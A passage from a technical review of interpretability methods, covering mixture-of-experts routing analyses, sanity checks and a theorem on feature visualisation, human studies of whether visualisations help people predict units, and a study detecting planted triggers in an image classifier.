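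A trained decoder is the better tool for finding out what someone could infer from intercepted routes, which was Nuriyev and Kulp's concern. Optimisation is better for finding out what the routes leave open, as long as the result matches them. Neither method can easily prove that information is missing, because the optimiser may fail to find a match and the decoder may need more training data. Nuriyev and Kulp's transformer, for example, became less accurate when they trained it on fewer tokens.

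Recovering the text is also weak evidence that the experts have meaningful roles. If a router assigned each word a different, arbitrary list of experts, a decoder could learn which list goes with which word and recover the text perfectly. Their results cover only short passages and records that include all 24 layers, and they didn't test a decoder on a different model from the one it was trained on.

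### What the router's scores leave out

A module receives much more information than the router used to select it. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, separate the two by splitting a vector $h$ into perpendicular parts:

$$h = h_{\text{vis}} + h_{\text{blind}}, \qquad R\,h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The router's scores depend only on $h_{\text{vis}}$, but the chosen expert processes both parts. For example, suppose the input is a vector of three numbers, and the router's scores for two experts are the first and second numbers. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) get the same scores and go to the same expert, which can then treat them very differently because of the third number.

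In the top-1 DNA, a patch's vector has 384 entries and a router produces 18 scores, so at least 366 independent directions have no effect on the choice at that step. After the last router, the route-matching target does not constrain these directions, which is one way a picture of peppers can match the route well and still end up as a spotlight.

The part of the vector that one router doesn't use can still affect the next router's choice. In six language models, Ye's group trained simple classifiers to predict the top expert from each part of the vector. From $h_{\text{vis}}$, the classifiers predicted the current layer's choice about 99% of the time but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. From $h_{\text{blind}}$, they predicted the next layer's choice about 65 to 75% of the time. A route over many layers therefore reflects different aspects of the input at different layers, and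 contains more information than any single choice would suggest.

The group also found that $h_{\text{blind}}$ carries most of the information about a token's language, identity and position, and concluded that routing depends little on such surface features. But in gpt-oss-20b, for example, $h_{\text{blind}}$ covers at least 2848 directions and $h_{\text{vis}}$ at most 32, so one would expect $h_{\text{blind}}$ to contain more information about almost anything. Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder recovered most tokens from the same model's routes, so token identity must affect routing, at least when all the layers are combined.

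### What a module does with its input

A module can be on a route and change little or nothing, yet route matching counts it the same as a module that transforms the patch completely. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that the router only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and the expert's output may be close to zero. To find the text on which an expert has the most influence, they therefore multiply the router's weight by the size of the expert's output. The equivalent in the DNA would be $\rho_i \lVert M_i(h) - h \rVert$, the size of the change that module $i$ makes to a patch's vector.

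The vision experiments of Tangtartharakul and Storrs show how the two can come apart. Their networks learned from 100,000 small, unlabelled photographs. In the tests described earlier, which bypassed the router, its score was not linearly related to the size of the output for any expert. For the network with four experts, these were the properties that best predicted each measure:

| Expert | Router's score | Size of the expert's output |
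|---|---|---|
| 1 | Furnishings, electronics, metallic | Electronics, black, transport |
| 2 | Animals, powdery or earthy, food | Fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky, animals |
| 3 | Furnishings, transport, electronics | Transport, long or thin, electronics |
| 4 | Animals, food, body parts | Animals, body parts, flying or sky |

Every expert in the table has at least one property that appears in both columns, and experts 3 and 4 have two. This supports a milder conclusion than Tangtartharakul and Storrs's claim that routing alone "systematically mischaracterises what experts encode". Expert 2, discussed earlier, shows the clearest difference between the columns.

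The size of an output is also a limited measure of what an expert computes, because two images can produce outputs of the same size that point in opposite directions. When the researchers trained classifiers on the full outputs, the classifiers could separate animals from objects using any of the four experts, and largely the same categories were easy or hard to tell apart for each expert. Although the experts responded most strongly to different images, knowing which one had processed an image would tell you little about which categories its output could distinguish.

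The expert that seemed selective for deer actually preferred grainy images with fine detail. The mistake came from the narrow first set of photographs and not from routing, since the researchers had bypassed the router in both tests. The DNA's "brass" and "puzzle" routes could be mislabelled in the same way. ImageNet has many more categories than that first set, but the "brass" route could still be for smooth, curved highlights, and patches from chrome taps or car bumpers might take it too.

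### Experts with several unrelated roles

Lasy and colleagues needed several features to explain when a router picks an expert, and they argue that experts in language models usually have several unrelated roles. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They argue that all 20 features would fall into one cluster if an expert served a single subject, and into about 16.6 if the features were random. The features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters per expert in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a smaller model. One expert was active for both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

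The prediction of a single cluster per expert seems too strict. Because gpt-oss-20b sends each token to four of 32 experts, the average expert handles an eighth of all tokens. If the 50 clusters were equally common, that would be about six clusters per expert, even if each cluster always went to a fixed set of four experts. Those six could be closely related, like anatomy and diseases. An average of 11.3 is well above six, so the evidence favours mixed roles, though less strongly than a comparison with one cluster suggests.

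Lasy's group offers two reasons why such mixtures might develop. First, subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, many models are trained with a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, so when a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to split each subject among many experts. The DNA had no such penalty, so only the first reason could apply to it.

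The RouterInterp method describes an expert by listing its roles. It collects passages in which a relevant feature is active, including some where the router chose the expert and some where it didn't. A language model compares them and writes a description, which a second language model uses to predict whether the router chose the expert in new passages. On gpt-oss-20b the predictions had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.49. A list of the expert's most common words scored 0.30, and always answering yes would score 0.26. The descriptions predicted routing better than the word list but left much of it unexplained. With one setting of the autoencoder, only 47% of the positive predictions were correct.

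Herbst and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same kind of model. They found that single neurons inside experts were more often specific to one concept than neurons in ordinary networks, and that many experts seemed to perform one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Lasy's group tested the Herbst method on gpt-oss-20b and got an F1 score of 0.38, whereas Herbst's group had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts. But Herbst's group had used the passages where an expert had the most influence, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering yes would score 0.67. Lasy's group used more ordinary passages, of which only 15% were positive. Both findings could be correct if an expert has its strongest effect in one narrow task but also receives many other tokens.

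### Whole routes as the unit of meaning

Experts with mixed roles can still form routes with a clear meaning. Suppose expert A receives brackets and Spanish verbs, and expert B in the next layer receives brackets and herbs. A token that goes through A and then B is probably a bracket.

Ye and colleagues tested this idea on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. They recorded the top expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens with identical routes. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in all three languages. They also followed 500 colons through 48 layers of a different model. The colons took visibly different routes depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

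Nine choices among 32 experts allow about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ routes, so requiring identical routes is very strict, and the resulting groups would be more uniform than those of a single expert even if the routers had learned nothing about meaning. To find out what the routers contribute, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters at each layer, using $h_{\text{vis}}$, $h_{\text{blind}}$ or the whole vector, and grouped tokens that stayed together across all nine layers. In each case, an automatic rating classed at least 95% of the groups as interpretable, but the groups from $h_{\text{vis}}$ were more varied. Ten tokens from a group included 4.3 different tokens on average with $h_{\text{vis}}$, compared with 1.1 with $h_{\text{blind}}$ and 1.4 with the whole vector.

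This is good evidence that the part of the vector the router uses groups different words with related functions, while the rest mostly groups repetitions of the same word. It doesn't show that the router's part is the only interpretable one. The group also doesn't report a comparison with the same number of random directions, which might lose information about exact words simply because there are few of them. The colons differ in context as well as function, since type annotations occur in code and introductory colons mostly in prose. Comparing the colons in a time and a type annotation within the same program would be a stricter test.

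Gu and colleagues likewise found routes that mostly carried punctuation, people's names or verbs such as "said". But similar routing doesn't always mean similar content. Wang and colleagues found that in deeper layers, texts on unrelated subjects could use nearly the same experts while a model read its prompt, and that their routing diverged once the model began to write. Someone who recorded only the routing during reading could have mistaken them for texts on the same subject.

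## Whether synthetic images are processed like natural ones

A synthetic image can activate a unit strongly without producing the activations in earlier layers that photographs produce. Suppose a unit for "cat" adds up the activations of three earlier units, which respond to fur, ears and whiskers. A photograph of a cat might give these units activations of 3, 3 and 3, while an optimised image gives them 30, 0 and 0. The optimised image produces a sum of 30, compared with 9 for the photograph, but someone who saw only that image could wrongly conclude that the network recognises cats in photographs by their fur alone.

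In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed a sanity check for this problem. They ran the finished image through the network again and compared its activations, layer by layer, with those of photographs.

### The sanity check

They tested Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, with the optimisation method from *Feature Visualization*. They tested only units that stand for output categories, because the training labels establish what these units should respond to. For each of 10 randomly chosen ImageNet categories, they made 10 images and compared them with photographs that the network classifies correctly.

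To compare two images at a given layer, they use Spearman's correlation, which ranks the layer's activations for each image from lowest to highest and correlates the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because only the order counts, an optimised image that produces the same pattern of activations as a photograph, but ten times as strong, still has a correlation of 1 with it.

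A raw correlation is hard to interpret, since any two images will have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measure three averages at each layer: $s_{\text{same}}$ for two photographs of the same category, $s_{\text{diff}}$ for two photographs of different categories, and $s_{\text{syn}}$ for a synthetic image and a photograph of its category. The score is

$$\frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

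A score of 1 means the synthetic image for "cat" is as similar to photographs of cats as they are to one another, and a score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of a pizza is. If the three averages were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.32, the score would be 0.2.

The largest layer has 802,816 activations, and computing a single correlation there takes about a third of a second. The group estimated that comparing all the validation photographs across categories at all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1800 years, so they used only 10 categories and a fraction of the possible pairs.

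The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity showed the same pattern. Some of the rise is unavoidable, because the network's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the activations just before the output, and an image can't maximise that sum without activating units that raise it.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in its edges and colours. But some layers with scores near 0 are ones that *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects. At those layers, a visualisation of a cat ought to have something in common with photographs of cats. They conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

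### What a score near zero leaves open

A synthetic image can score 0 and still have something in common with its category. Photographs resemble one another in ways unrelated to their subject. For example, they tend to have an object near the middle and large smooth areas around it. This similarity raises both averages for photographs, but an optimised image filled with repeated cat faces lacks it.

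Suppose two photographs of different categories have a correlation of 0.30, and two of the same category have a correlation of 0.35. A synthetic image that shares everything specific to cats but lacks some of the general similarity between photographs might have a correlation of 0.25 with photographs of pizza and 0.30 with photographs of cats. Its score would be 0, even though its correlation is 0.05 higher with cats than with pizza, the same difference as for a real photograph of a cat. Detecting this would also require comparing synthetic images with photographs of other categories, which the published check doesn't do. One could also average each channel over all positions before correlating, to remove the effect of the picture's arrangement.

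The scale is also unstable where the two averages for photographs are nearly equal. Geirhos's group left out the few layers where the averages differed by less than 0.01, but at a layer where they differ by 0.02, an error of 0.01 in $s_{\text{syn}}$ still shifts the score by 0.5. The group reduced this noise by smoothing the curve over seven neighbouring layers, and a long run of scores near 0 is unlikely to be due to measurement error.

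To test whether the synthetic images fail simply because they are unlike the training data, the group recalculated both averages for photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same categories, on which standard classifiers are roughly 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate. NINCO has only photographs of things outside the ImageNet categories. In all but the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same thing still produced more similar activations than a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph of its category did. The group concludes that a shift away from the training data isn't enough to explain the result, unless the shift is much larger for synthetic images than for NINCO.

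That qualification matters because NINCO's pictures are still photographs. The control also compares pairs of images from the same collection, which share whatever makes that collection unusual, whereas a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph do not. A closer parallel would compare photographs of cats with drawings of cats that the network classifies correctly. If the drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, a low score would be weaker evidence against a visualisation.

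The check covered one network, one visualisation method and units in the last layer only. For units in earlier layers, there are fewer layers in which the processing of synthetic images and photographs can diverge. For a first-layer unit there are none, and the optimised image is a copy of the filter. One could extend the check to a middle layer by replacing the category's photographs with those that most activate the unit. This would be harder for a unit such as the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, because its top photographs differ so much.

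Within those limits, the result weakens a common inference from optimised images to natural ones. The optimised image for "cat" shows that a certain pattern can strongly activate the cat unit, but it gives little reason to think that the middle layers respond to the same pattern in photographs of cats.

### Methods that do better on the check

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) ran the check on its own images, using Pearson correlation. The method starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise, and maximises

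$$a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\lVert f_l(\tau(x)) - f_l(\tau(x_0)) \rVert$$

where $f_l$ is the list of activations at a chosen layer and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images. The penalty holds the new image's activations near those of the photograph. If $\lambda$ is too small, the image drifts far from the photograph, and if it is too large, hardly anything changes. The choice of layer matters as well. Penalising differences between the pixels themselves allowed only faint patterns, and penalising a deep layer let new objects appear all over the picture. An early layer worked best, with changes concentrated in the parts of the photograph that already activated the unit.

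Ordinary visualisations again did badly on the check. The accentuated images were more similar to photographs of their category than those photographs were to one another, so the paper calls them "supernatural".

An image can score above 1 if it isolates what a category's photographs have in common. Suppose the activations for each photograph combine a part shared across the category with an independent part. If the activations for any two photographs have a correlation of 0.36, those for an image with only the shared part have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$ with those for each photograph. Maximising a category's score probably strengthens what its photographs share. The accentuated images may therefore be unusually typical of their category, but that doesn't make them better explanations of how the network processes a particular photograph.

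Much of the agreement also comes from the method itself, because an image that starts as a photograph of the right category begins with a score of about 1, and the penalty limits how far the score can fall. With $\lambda$ at zero, the activations drifted towards those of ordinary visualisations. With a very large $\lambda$, the early layers scored well but the later layers' scores got worse. The high scores at moderate settings therefore show that one can amplify a category in a photograph without changing the network's activations much, but not that the network had used the added details.

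*Feature Accentuation* gives the example of a photograph of an iguana optimised towards a category that it strongly inhibits, such as "school bus". Optimisation still changed the picture substantially, so a viewer could easily conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. As a remedy, the paper adds a mask that shows only the regions that contributed to the original activation. The mask is scaled by comparison with many other photographs, so an image with nothing bus-like in it can come out almost entirely masked. The paper also acknowledges that exposing a misleading cue may require an image quite unlike the starting photograph, which the penalty discourages.

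One of the measures on which MACO beat the Fourier method, the distance from photographs of the category, is related to this check. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), it compares images by their representations in the network's intermediate layers. But this distance means little unless it is compared with the distance between photographs of different categories, so MACO could have beaten the Fourier method and still failed the check. *Sparks of Explainability* also cautions that none of MACO's measures is sufficient on its own. Görgün and colleagues optimise VITAL's images to reproduce the activation statistics of photographs, so part of their agreement with photographs would also result from the optimisation itself.

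According to Geirhos and colleagues, a trustworthy visualisation must pass the check, but passing is not sufficient. They imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to grass and its visualisation shows a realistic cow in a field, the image will pass, because the network processes it like a photograph of a cow. The viewer will still draw the wrong conclusion about the unit. Since any ordinary photograph passes, a method can also improve its score just by making more realistic images, and even a generator that always draws lawn mowers on grass could pass.

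### Route-matched images

Geirhos and colleagues use "path" to mean the pattern of activations that an image produces across the layers, whereas Cowsik and colleagues use it to mean a patch's route. Route matching makes a synthetic image's routes match a photograph's, but their activations may still differ.

Suppose a patch of the photograph and the corresponding patch of the synthetic image both go to module 7. Four units in that module have activations of 5, 0, 3 and 1 for the photograph's patch, and 0, 4, 1 and 3 for the synthetic one. The order is exactly reversed, so Spearman's correlation is −1, but the objective still gives the synthetic image full credit because both patches took the same route.

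Matching the routes constrains part of the computation. If an image has identical routes, the same groups of patches exchange information through attention, though the information itself can differ. The later routers add an indirect constraint, because the earlier modules' outputs must lead to the recorded choices.

Cowsik's group reports no comparison of activations between synthetic and natural images. The nearest substitute is the network's classifications, which were correct for the hummingbird but not for the peppers.

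The check would be simple to run on these images because each has its own reference photograph. At every step, one could correlate each patch's vector with the vector at the same position in the photograph. As for Inception-V1, photographs of the same category would set the top of the similarity scale, and photographs of other categories the bottom. Counting matching routing choices could not replace this check, because the optimisation maximises the probability of exactly those choices.

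A more demanding version would compare a synthetic patch with natural patches that took the same route. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs contain 9.8 million patches, which should provide plenty of examples for the common routes. If the synthetic patches' vectors fell within the normal range for their routes, that would support the group's description of the results as "typical images" that follow those routes. If the vectors fell well outside that range, the images would show only that unusual inputs can also take those routes, much as an unrecognisable metamer can produce the same activations as a photograph.

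### What a function's extremes reveal

Even a perfect visualisation might not tell a viewer much about how a unit responds to other images. To prove a theorem about this, Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the optimisation always succeeds, giving the viewer the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. The viewer must then predict $f(x)$ for every other image $x$, using any rule.

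Guessing the halfway value, $(f_{\min} + f_{\max})/2$, for every image is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that for many kinds of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any rule and any visualisation, some function of the same kind has exactly the extremes shown, and the rule is wrong about that function by at least half the range on some image.

Their proof uses two functions of a single number $x$. For example, $x$ could measure how far a picture of a blank wall ($x = 0$) has changed into a picture of a dog's head ($x = 1$).

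| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A's activation stays at zero until $x = 0.5$, then rises in a straight line to its maximum at $x = 1$. B's activation rises in a straight line from zero at $x = 0$, reaches its maximum at $x = 0.5$ and stays there. The blank wall gives both units their lowest activation and the dog's head gives both their highest, but the picture halfway between them doesn't activate A at all and activates B fully. A viewer who sees only the extremes has to make the same guess for both units, and any guess at $x = 0.5$ is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The viewer can't tell whether the activation there is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

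A and B have flat parts, so their extremes aren't unique, but the argument doesn't depend on this. If both flat parts sloped upwards very slightly, each unit would have a single lowest and a single highest point, and the values in the middle would barely change.

A network can compute either function with a single rectifier, since A is $\max(0, 2x - 1)$ and B is $1 - \max(0, 1 - 2x)$. Knowing that the network was trained to minimise its error doesn't help, because each function is the best fit to some possible training data. For example, A fits best if each $x$ is labelled 1 with probability $A(x)$ and 0 otherwise.

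Geirhos and colleagues work through progressively stronger assumptions:

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can the viewer predict other activations, at least approximately? | Can the viewer tell whether they are nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its error | No | No |
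| Its slope never exceeds a known limit $L$ | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat or straight pieces) | No | No |
| It is monotonic (raising an input never reverses the direction of change) | No | No |
| It is convex (never above the straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
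| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A convex function can't rise above the straight line from its minimum to its maximum, which rules out B. Functions such as $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = \max(0, 2x - 1)$ are still possible. At $x = 0.5$ they give 0.5 and 0, so any guess is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them. At $x = 0.7$ they give 0.7 and 0.4, which are on opposite sides of the halfway value.

A limit on the slope helps only if it is tight. A and B are never steeper than 2, so knowing that the slope is at most 2 excludes neither. If the limit were 1, the function would have to be the straight line from 0 to 1, and the extremes would determine it. Geirhos's group notes a connection between small slopes and adversarial robustness. This fits with the recognisable images Engstrom and colleagues got from robust networks, but a viewer would still need to know a tight enough limit for the particular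 network.

Several inputs can be too few for a viewer to tell what function a unit computes, even when the function is just a weighted sum. Suppose images have two pixels, and one unit computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ while another computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. For both, the all-black image gives the lowest activation, 0, and the all-white image gives the highest, 1. But the units respond differently to an image with only the left pixel lit, with activations of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively.

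This failure depends on the constraint. When each pixel can take any value between 0 and 1, maximising a weighted sum sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0, so the image shows only the signs of the weights. Erhan and colleagues' 2009 method instead fixes the norm of the image. The best image is then a scaled copy of the weights, which distinguishes the two units. Geirhos and colleagues point out that regularisation could make such functions predictable. An image prior can therefore sometimes make an image more informative about a unit, as well as suppressing noise.

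### Trained networks and worst cases

The theorem proves that predictions can fail, but it doesn't establish how often they fail for networks that people train. Its criterion is also severe, because it counts only the largest error over all possible images, including meaningless noise. In the example above, guessing a straight line from 0 to 1 is wrong by 0.5 at the midpoint for both A and B, so by this criterion it is no better than always guessing 0.5. Averaged over all values of $x$, however, the straight line is wrong by only 0.25 for either unit, compared with 0.375 for the constant guess, so knowing where the extremes are does reduce the average error.

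Geirhos and colleagues answer the objection that their proof deals only with worst cases by arguing that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which ordinary training could easily produce. How often training does produce them is an open problem, and they think solving it would require a much better understanding of which functions training tends to find. When people use visualisations to predict a unit's response to photographs and do better than chance, this doesn't contradict the theorem, since their assumptions may happen to suit that unit. However, they have no way of knowing beforehand which units their assumptions suit.

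The group also looked for evidence of the theory in a real network. If simple functions are easier to understand from their extremes, people should find visualisations more helpful for units that behave more linearly. For each of 84 units in Inception-V1, the group took 20 strongly activating photographs, optimised them further for 512 steps, and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradients turned less at the start of the optimisation also had higher scores in an earlier experiment on how well people understood them (Spearman's correlation −0.36, $p = 0.001$). The correlation weakened when the group included all 512 steps, and a different measure of linearity showed none (0.02, $p = 0.86$). The group calls the result preliminary. Because they tried two measures and many path lengths, the one clear correlation is weaker evidence than its $p$-value suggests.

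In practice, hardly anyone relies on an optimised image alone. A single extra measurement can be very informative. For example, running the halfway picture through the network would distinguish A from B. But the theorem still applies if the only images added are the photographs that activate a unit most, because two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ greatly elsewhere, even close to those peaks.

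Zhou and colleagues identify a related problem with selecting every photograph whose activation exceeds a threshold. For a rare feature, most of the selected photographs lie only just above the threshold, so moving it slightly can change much of the selection and what the feature seems to mean. In an artificial two-dimensional example, they compared a sharp threshold with a gradual reweighting of all the images, both adjusted to give an average activation of 6. Raising this average by 0.08 changed the selection about twice as much with the threshold as with the reweighting (0.032 against 0.015, on a scale where 1 means no overlap). Reweighting also keeps some images with moderate activations, where A and B differ.

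Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also ask anyone who proposes a new method to run the sanity check, and advise always combining visualisations with other evidence, such as photographs from a dataset. The dog-fur unit in GoogLeNet is a good example of using visualisation to suggest a hypothesis and photographs to test it. A stricter test of whether the unit responds to texture would compare its activations on photographs chosen in advance, some showing the texture but no dog and others showing a dog but not the texture. Photographs can mislead too, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that even the combined evidence may not be reliable if someone has manipulated the network. They showed that a person with access to a network can completely change its visualisations while keeping its behaviour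 on natural images almost the same.

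## Whether the images help people predict or diagnose a network

The theorem on extremes concerns the largest error over all possible images. Most people who use visualisations have a more modest aim, such as predicting which of two photographs will activate a unit more. Several groups have tested whether the images help with such tasks.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran what they believe were the first such experiments on units inside a network, reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They used channels of GoogLeNet and the method from *Feature Visualization* (2017). Each participant saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible, then had to choose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly, a choice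 that guessing would get right 50% of the time. To make the task as easy as possible, the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic example images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without examples, they did little better than guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised by the result.

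In a second experiment, 23 people answered correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% of the time with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, the figures fell to 64% and 73%. Papers often present a unit with a single optimised image, the condition that gave 64%, while guessing would give 50%.

People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Participants scored only slightly higher on channels that looked especially interpretable than on random ones, and the difference wasn't significant. So cherry-picked examples in papers may be less misleading than critics feared. But an experiment with ten people could easily miss a moderate difference.

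Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as examples because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. That is a fair answer if the aim is prediction, but people can also succeed at the task without understanding the unit. Suppose a unit responds to floppy ears, and its top photographs all show spaniels. The correct test photograph will probably show a spaniel too, so a participant who thinks the unit responds to curly fur will still choose correctly. Synthetic images offer fewer incidental similarities of this kind than photographs do.

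### Covering part of a photograph

Advocates of synthetic images argue that optimisation can separate the features that activate a unit from those that merely appear alongside them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more. Both copies show the same subject, such as a spaniel, so recognising it doesn't help participants choose.

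The study recruited 323 people online, and its two first authors also took the test as experts. Each online participant in the main experiment saw one kind of example image or none:

| Examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Guessing would again give 50%. People did better even without examples, probably because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the background. A simple rule that always keeps the most prominent object visible scored 63%, as did one that covers the patch with the least contrast.

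A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, defines an explanation's utility as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. Synthetic images raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points in the first experiment of 2020 but by only 7 in the occlusion task. For photographs, the gain fell from about 40 points to about 7. Photographs may have done better in the first experiment largely because they resembled the test images overall, which doesn't help in the occlusion task, where both copies show the same scene.

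The experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so the low scores weren't due to careless participants. But some questions may have had no clear answer. A square covering about a sixth of a 224 × 224 image can hide several features at once, and the two copies sometimes produced similar activations. Participants tended to do better when the activations differed more. The results also come from only 18 units, and scores for most of them were close to chance or just above it. The results don't support the claim that synthetic images are better at isolating causes, but a finer test, with smaller squares or edited features, might still show an advantage.

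### Larger models and less extreme photographs

By 2023, vision models had become much larger and more accurate than GoogLeNet, and some researchers hoped that their units would be easier to understand. A larger model can have separate units for more features, so fewer units should respond to several unrelated things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) by repeating the two-photograph task on nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images with captions. More than 1900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

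People shown photographs as examples answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were slightly harder. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every model. They helped significantly more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, which is consistent with the clearer images Engstrom's group got from robust networks, but photographs still helped much more.

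The study also made the task harder for two of the models. The original test photographs were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. In the harder version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell almost to 50% with synthetic images as examples, and it also dropped sharply with natural ones. Knowing what a unit responds to most strongly therefore gave people little idea of how it responds to images that activate it slightly less.

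Zimmermann and colleagues defend the harder version as fair because each unit's activations have a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster of very high values, so the test photographs and the examples should activate the unit for the same reason. That doesn't quite follow, because a unit that responds to both cat faces and car bodies could also have a smooth distribution, with cats at the very top and cars just below. Someone who had seen only cats would do badly on the cars even if the examples were perfectly clear, though that would still show a limit on what a viewer can learn from the top images.

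All three studies used the 2017 method or an adaptation of it, so they are better evidence about that method than about feature visualisation in general. VITAL has since done better than MACO and the 2017 method in the user study in its own paper, but that study compared only synthetic methods, so it doesn't show whether the newer images help people as much as photographs do.

Much of the later work has tried to replace the human participants. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) automates the same task with an image similarity measure, which chooses the test photograph that looks more like the examples. It uses photographs as the examples because synthetic images had consistently scored lower with people. *Mechanistic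 understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and how many different meanings they contain, and checks these scores against human judgements. A similarity measure can replace a person in matching images that look alike, but it can't show that anyone understands why the unit responds.

### Planted triggers

Researchers usually don't know what a unit inside a network responds to, so they can't say whether an explanation of it is correct. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting known faults. They retrained a ResNet50 on data that included altered images, so that certain triggers caused it to give a wrong answer. Then they tested whether synthetic images helped people identify the triggers.

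There were twelve triggers of three types:

| Type | Example | Wrong answer | How often the example works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar fur | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the picture | Fork | Cicada | 30.8% |

The study compared nine ways of synthesising images. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which maximised the activation of either the output unit for the wrong answer or ten units in the layer before it. Most of the others searched for a patch that would cause the wrong answer when pasted into ordinary photographs. For each method, 100 people looked at the ten best images for each trigger and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods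 together.

No single method reached 50% on average. The Fourier versions of feature visualisation were among the worst, and the researchers found no compelling evidence that they worked. Showing all the methods together gave the highest average, but not by a significant margin. Nobody could reliably identify the style triggers with any method.

However, one version of feature visualisation was among the best methods. It maximised the same output unit as one of the Fourier versions, but it generated the image with a small network and adjusted that network's weights instead of the image's frequencies. The classifier, target and trigger were the same, so the difference in results must come from how the two versions represent and search for images. In this case, the choice of image prior affected whether people found the fault, as well as how the picture looked.

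An ordinary feature visualisation can miss a trigger because the output unit also responds to other things. The unit for "bullfrog" still responds to bullfrogs after the retraining, so a picture full of frogs may activate it enough without a smiley emoji. Visualising the ten units in the previous layer was even less useful than visualising the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a combination of units, each of which also responds to things unrelated to the trigger.

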